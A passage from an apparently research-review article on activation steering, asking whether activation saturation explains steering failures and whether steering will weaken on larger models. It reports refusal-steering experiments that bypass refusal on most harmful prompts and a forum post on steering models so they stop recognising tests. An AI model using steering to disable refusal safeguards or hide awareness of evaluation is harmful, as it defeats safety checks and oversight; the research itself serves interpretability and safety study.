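They also tested why the answer stayed on topic after a restart. With steering still on, answers scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from nothing, 30.4 when they continued ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 when they continued the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

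Explicit restarts, at 3.8%, are too rare to explain most failures, although that count excludes answers that drift back to the topic without an explicit restart. Recovery in later text also can't explain the reversals that Tan, Braun and their colleagues found, because they measured only a single answer token. Other components could compensate while the model computes that token, but none of these studies tested for this kind of redundancy.

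### How steering works inside the model

Cheng and colleagues investigated which parts of the network carry a steering vector's effect, using vectors that cause or prevent refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They separated a vector's effect on attention weights, which determine how much an attention head draws from each token, from its effect on value vectors, which determine what the head copies from those tokens.

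They steered the models while holding one of these at its unsteered value in every layer. In separate tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to the value calculation or to the MLPs. The table shows how much steering performance each change removed, averaged over the three models and two sets of 100 prompts, one harmful and one harmless.

| Change | Average loss of performance |
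|---|---|
| Freeze the attention weights | 8.83% |
| Freeze the value vectors | 64.00% |
| Remove the steering vector from the value inputs | 47.00% |
| Remove the steering vector from the MLP inputs | 45.17% |

Freezing the attention weights is equivalent to completely saturating every attention softmax, so steering can't change any of the weights. Refusal steering worked almost as well with the weights frozen. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 3B, where steering bypassed refusal on 70% of harmful prompts, down from 85%. Saturated attention weights are therefore unlikely to be a major obstacle to steering refusal.

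The freezing test is stronger evidence than Cheng and colleagues' circuit search because it doesn't use gradients. The search also found that almost none of the most important connections led to queries or keys, but it used averaged gradients, and a saturated softmax can make gradients through queries and keys misleadingly small.

The value pathway also has fewer places to saturate. Apart from normalisation, it only multiplies a steering vector by matrices, so the vector's direct contribution doesn't pass through an activation function or a softmax until after it leaves the attention head.

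The MLPs, however, carry a substantial part of the effect, and plateaus in GPT-2 Large disappeared when researchers froze the MLP outputs. A plateau created by MLPs could therefore still weaken a steering vector. The study also covers only one behaviour, and only vectors applied at a layer chosen because they work well there. Other vectors might fail because they would need to change which tokens the model attends to.

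### Will steering stop working on stronger models?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that simple steering vectors will soon become useless on the most capable models. Steering must be strong enough to stop the model from recovering but weak enough to keep it coherent. The post argues that this range of strengths narrows as models improve, and may eventually disappear. It focuses on using steering to stop models from recognising that they are being tested.

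The main evidence is a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Each model was asked what type of bird a caracara is and steered toward "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was the difference between the model's states for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. Five short Python problems tested whether the model still worked properly. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left their coding mostly intact, while the larger ones became incoherent first. Two more factual questions, tested only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

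One pair of words is very little data for a steering vector. Braun and colleagues found that even with 5 to 30 training examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied widely. Commenters on the post suggested steering at more layers and using better methods. One of them had tested Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, using a method that works through the model's weights, and saw no clear decline as model size increased.

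The post's author agrees that making a model state a specific false fact is probably harder than most uses of steering, but is still worried by the difference between small and large models. The author guesses that larger models store facts more redundantly across many layers. If so, redundancy, not saturation, would explain the difference, and steering more strongly at one layer might not help.

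Other studies differ on the effect of model size. Ali and colleagues found that steering became less effective as Llama 2 models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the larger model needed stronger steering but reached the same peak effect, with less damage to the text at high strengths. Vectors made from a single pair of descriptions even worked better in the larger model.

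These two findings could both be right. If a larger model's curve is stretched, the model will look harder to steer at any fixed strength below the peak. A stretched curve would also be consistent with a wider plateau, but a residual stream with a larger norm would have the same effect, because the vector would be smaller relative to it. In either case, a stronger vector would solve the problem, which contradicts the prediction that the usable range will close.

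Billa found that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia models rose with model size, from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. In *AXBENCH*, difference-of-means steering did about equally badly on both Gemma models, while prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger. The gap between steering and prompting may therefore widen even when steering gets no weaker.

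None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion parameters or any of the strongest current models. The prediction is plausible for false facts and single vectors, but the available evidence doesn't show a general decline and gives little reason to think saturation would cause one.

### How much of the failure is due to saturation?

No experiment has separated saturation from the other causes well enough to estimate what share of steering failures it explains. The variation that geometric predictors leave unexplained is not a good estimate of that share. Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation of 0.76 across all their models and datasets, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation in steerability. The remaining 42% includes measurement error, confounding and every other cause as well as saturation, and some of the 58% may itself reflect saturation, because some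 vectors may have been too short to move activations off a plateau.

Saturation is the most plausible explanation when a weak vector does nothing and a stronger one works. Plateaus around real activations make this likely to happen sometimes, but published steering curves don't show how often. Saturation is a weak explanation for consistent reversals, which account for a large part of the unreliability that Tan and colleagues reported. It also explains little of the poor performance that remains after researchers tune the steering strength, as *AXBENCH* did. On present evidence, saturation is probably a less important cause of steering failure than vectors that point in a poor direction.

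To test this directly, researchers could use vectors of equal length, vary α over positive and negative values for each prompt, record the logit difference, and check that the text remains coherent. They would also measure how far each prompt's state can move along the vector before the final layers respond. If a prompt's logit difference barely changes at α = 1 but moves the right way at α = 3, and the measured plateau ends between the two, the plateau is a good explanation for the weak effect at α = 1. If the logit difference moves the wrong way at every strength, the vector's direction is wrong for that prompt, and a stronger vector will make the result worse.
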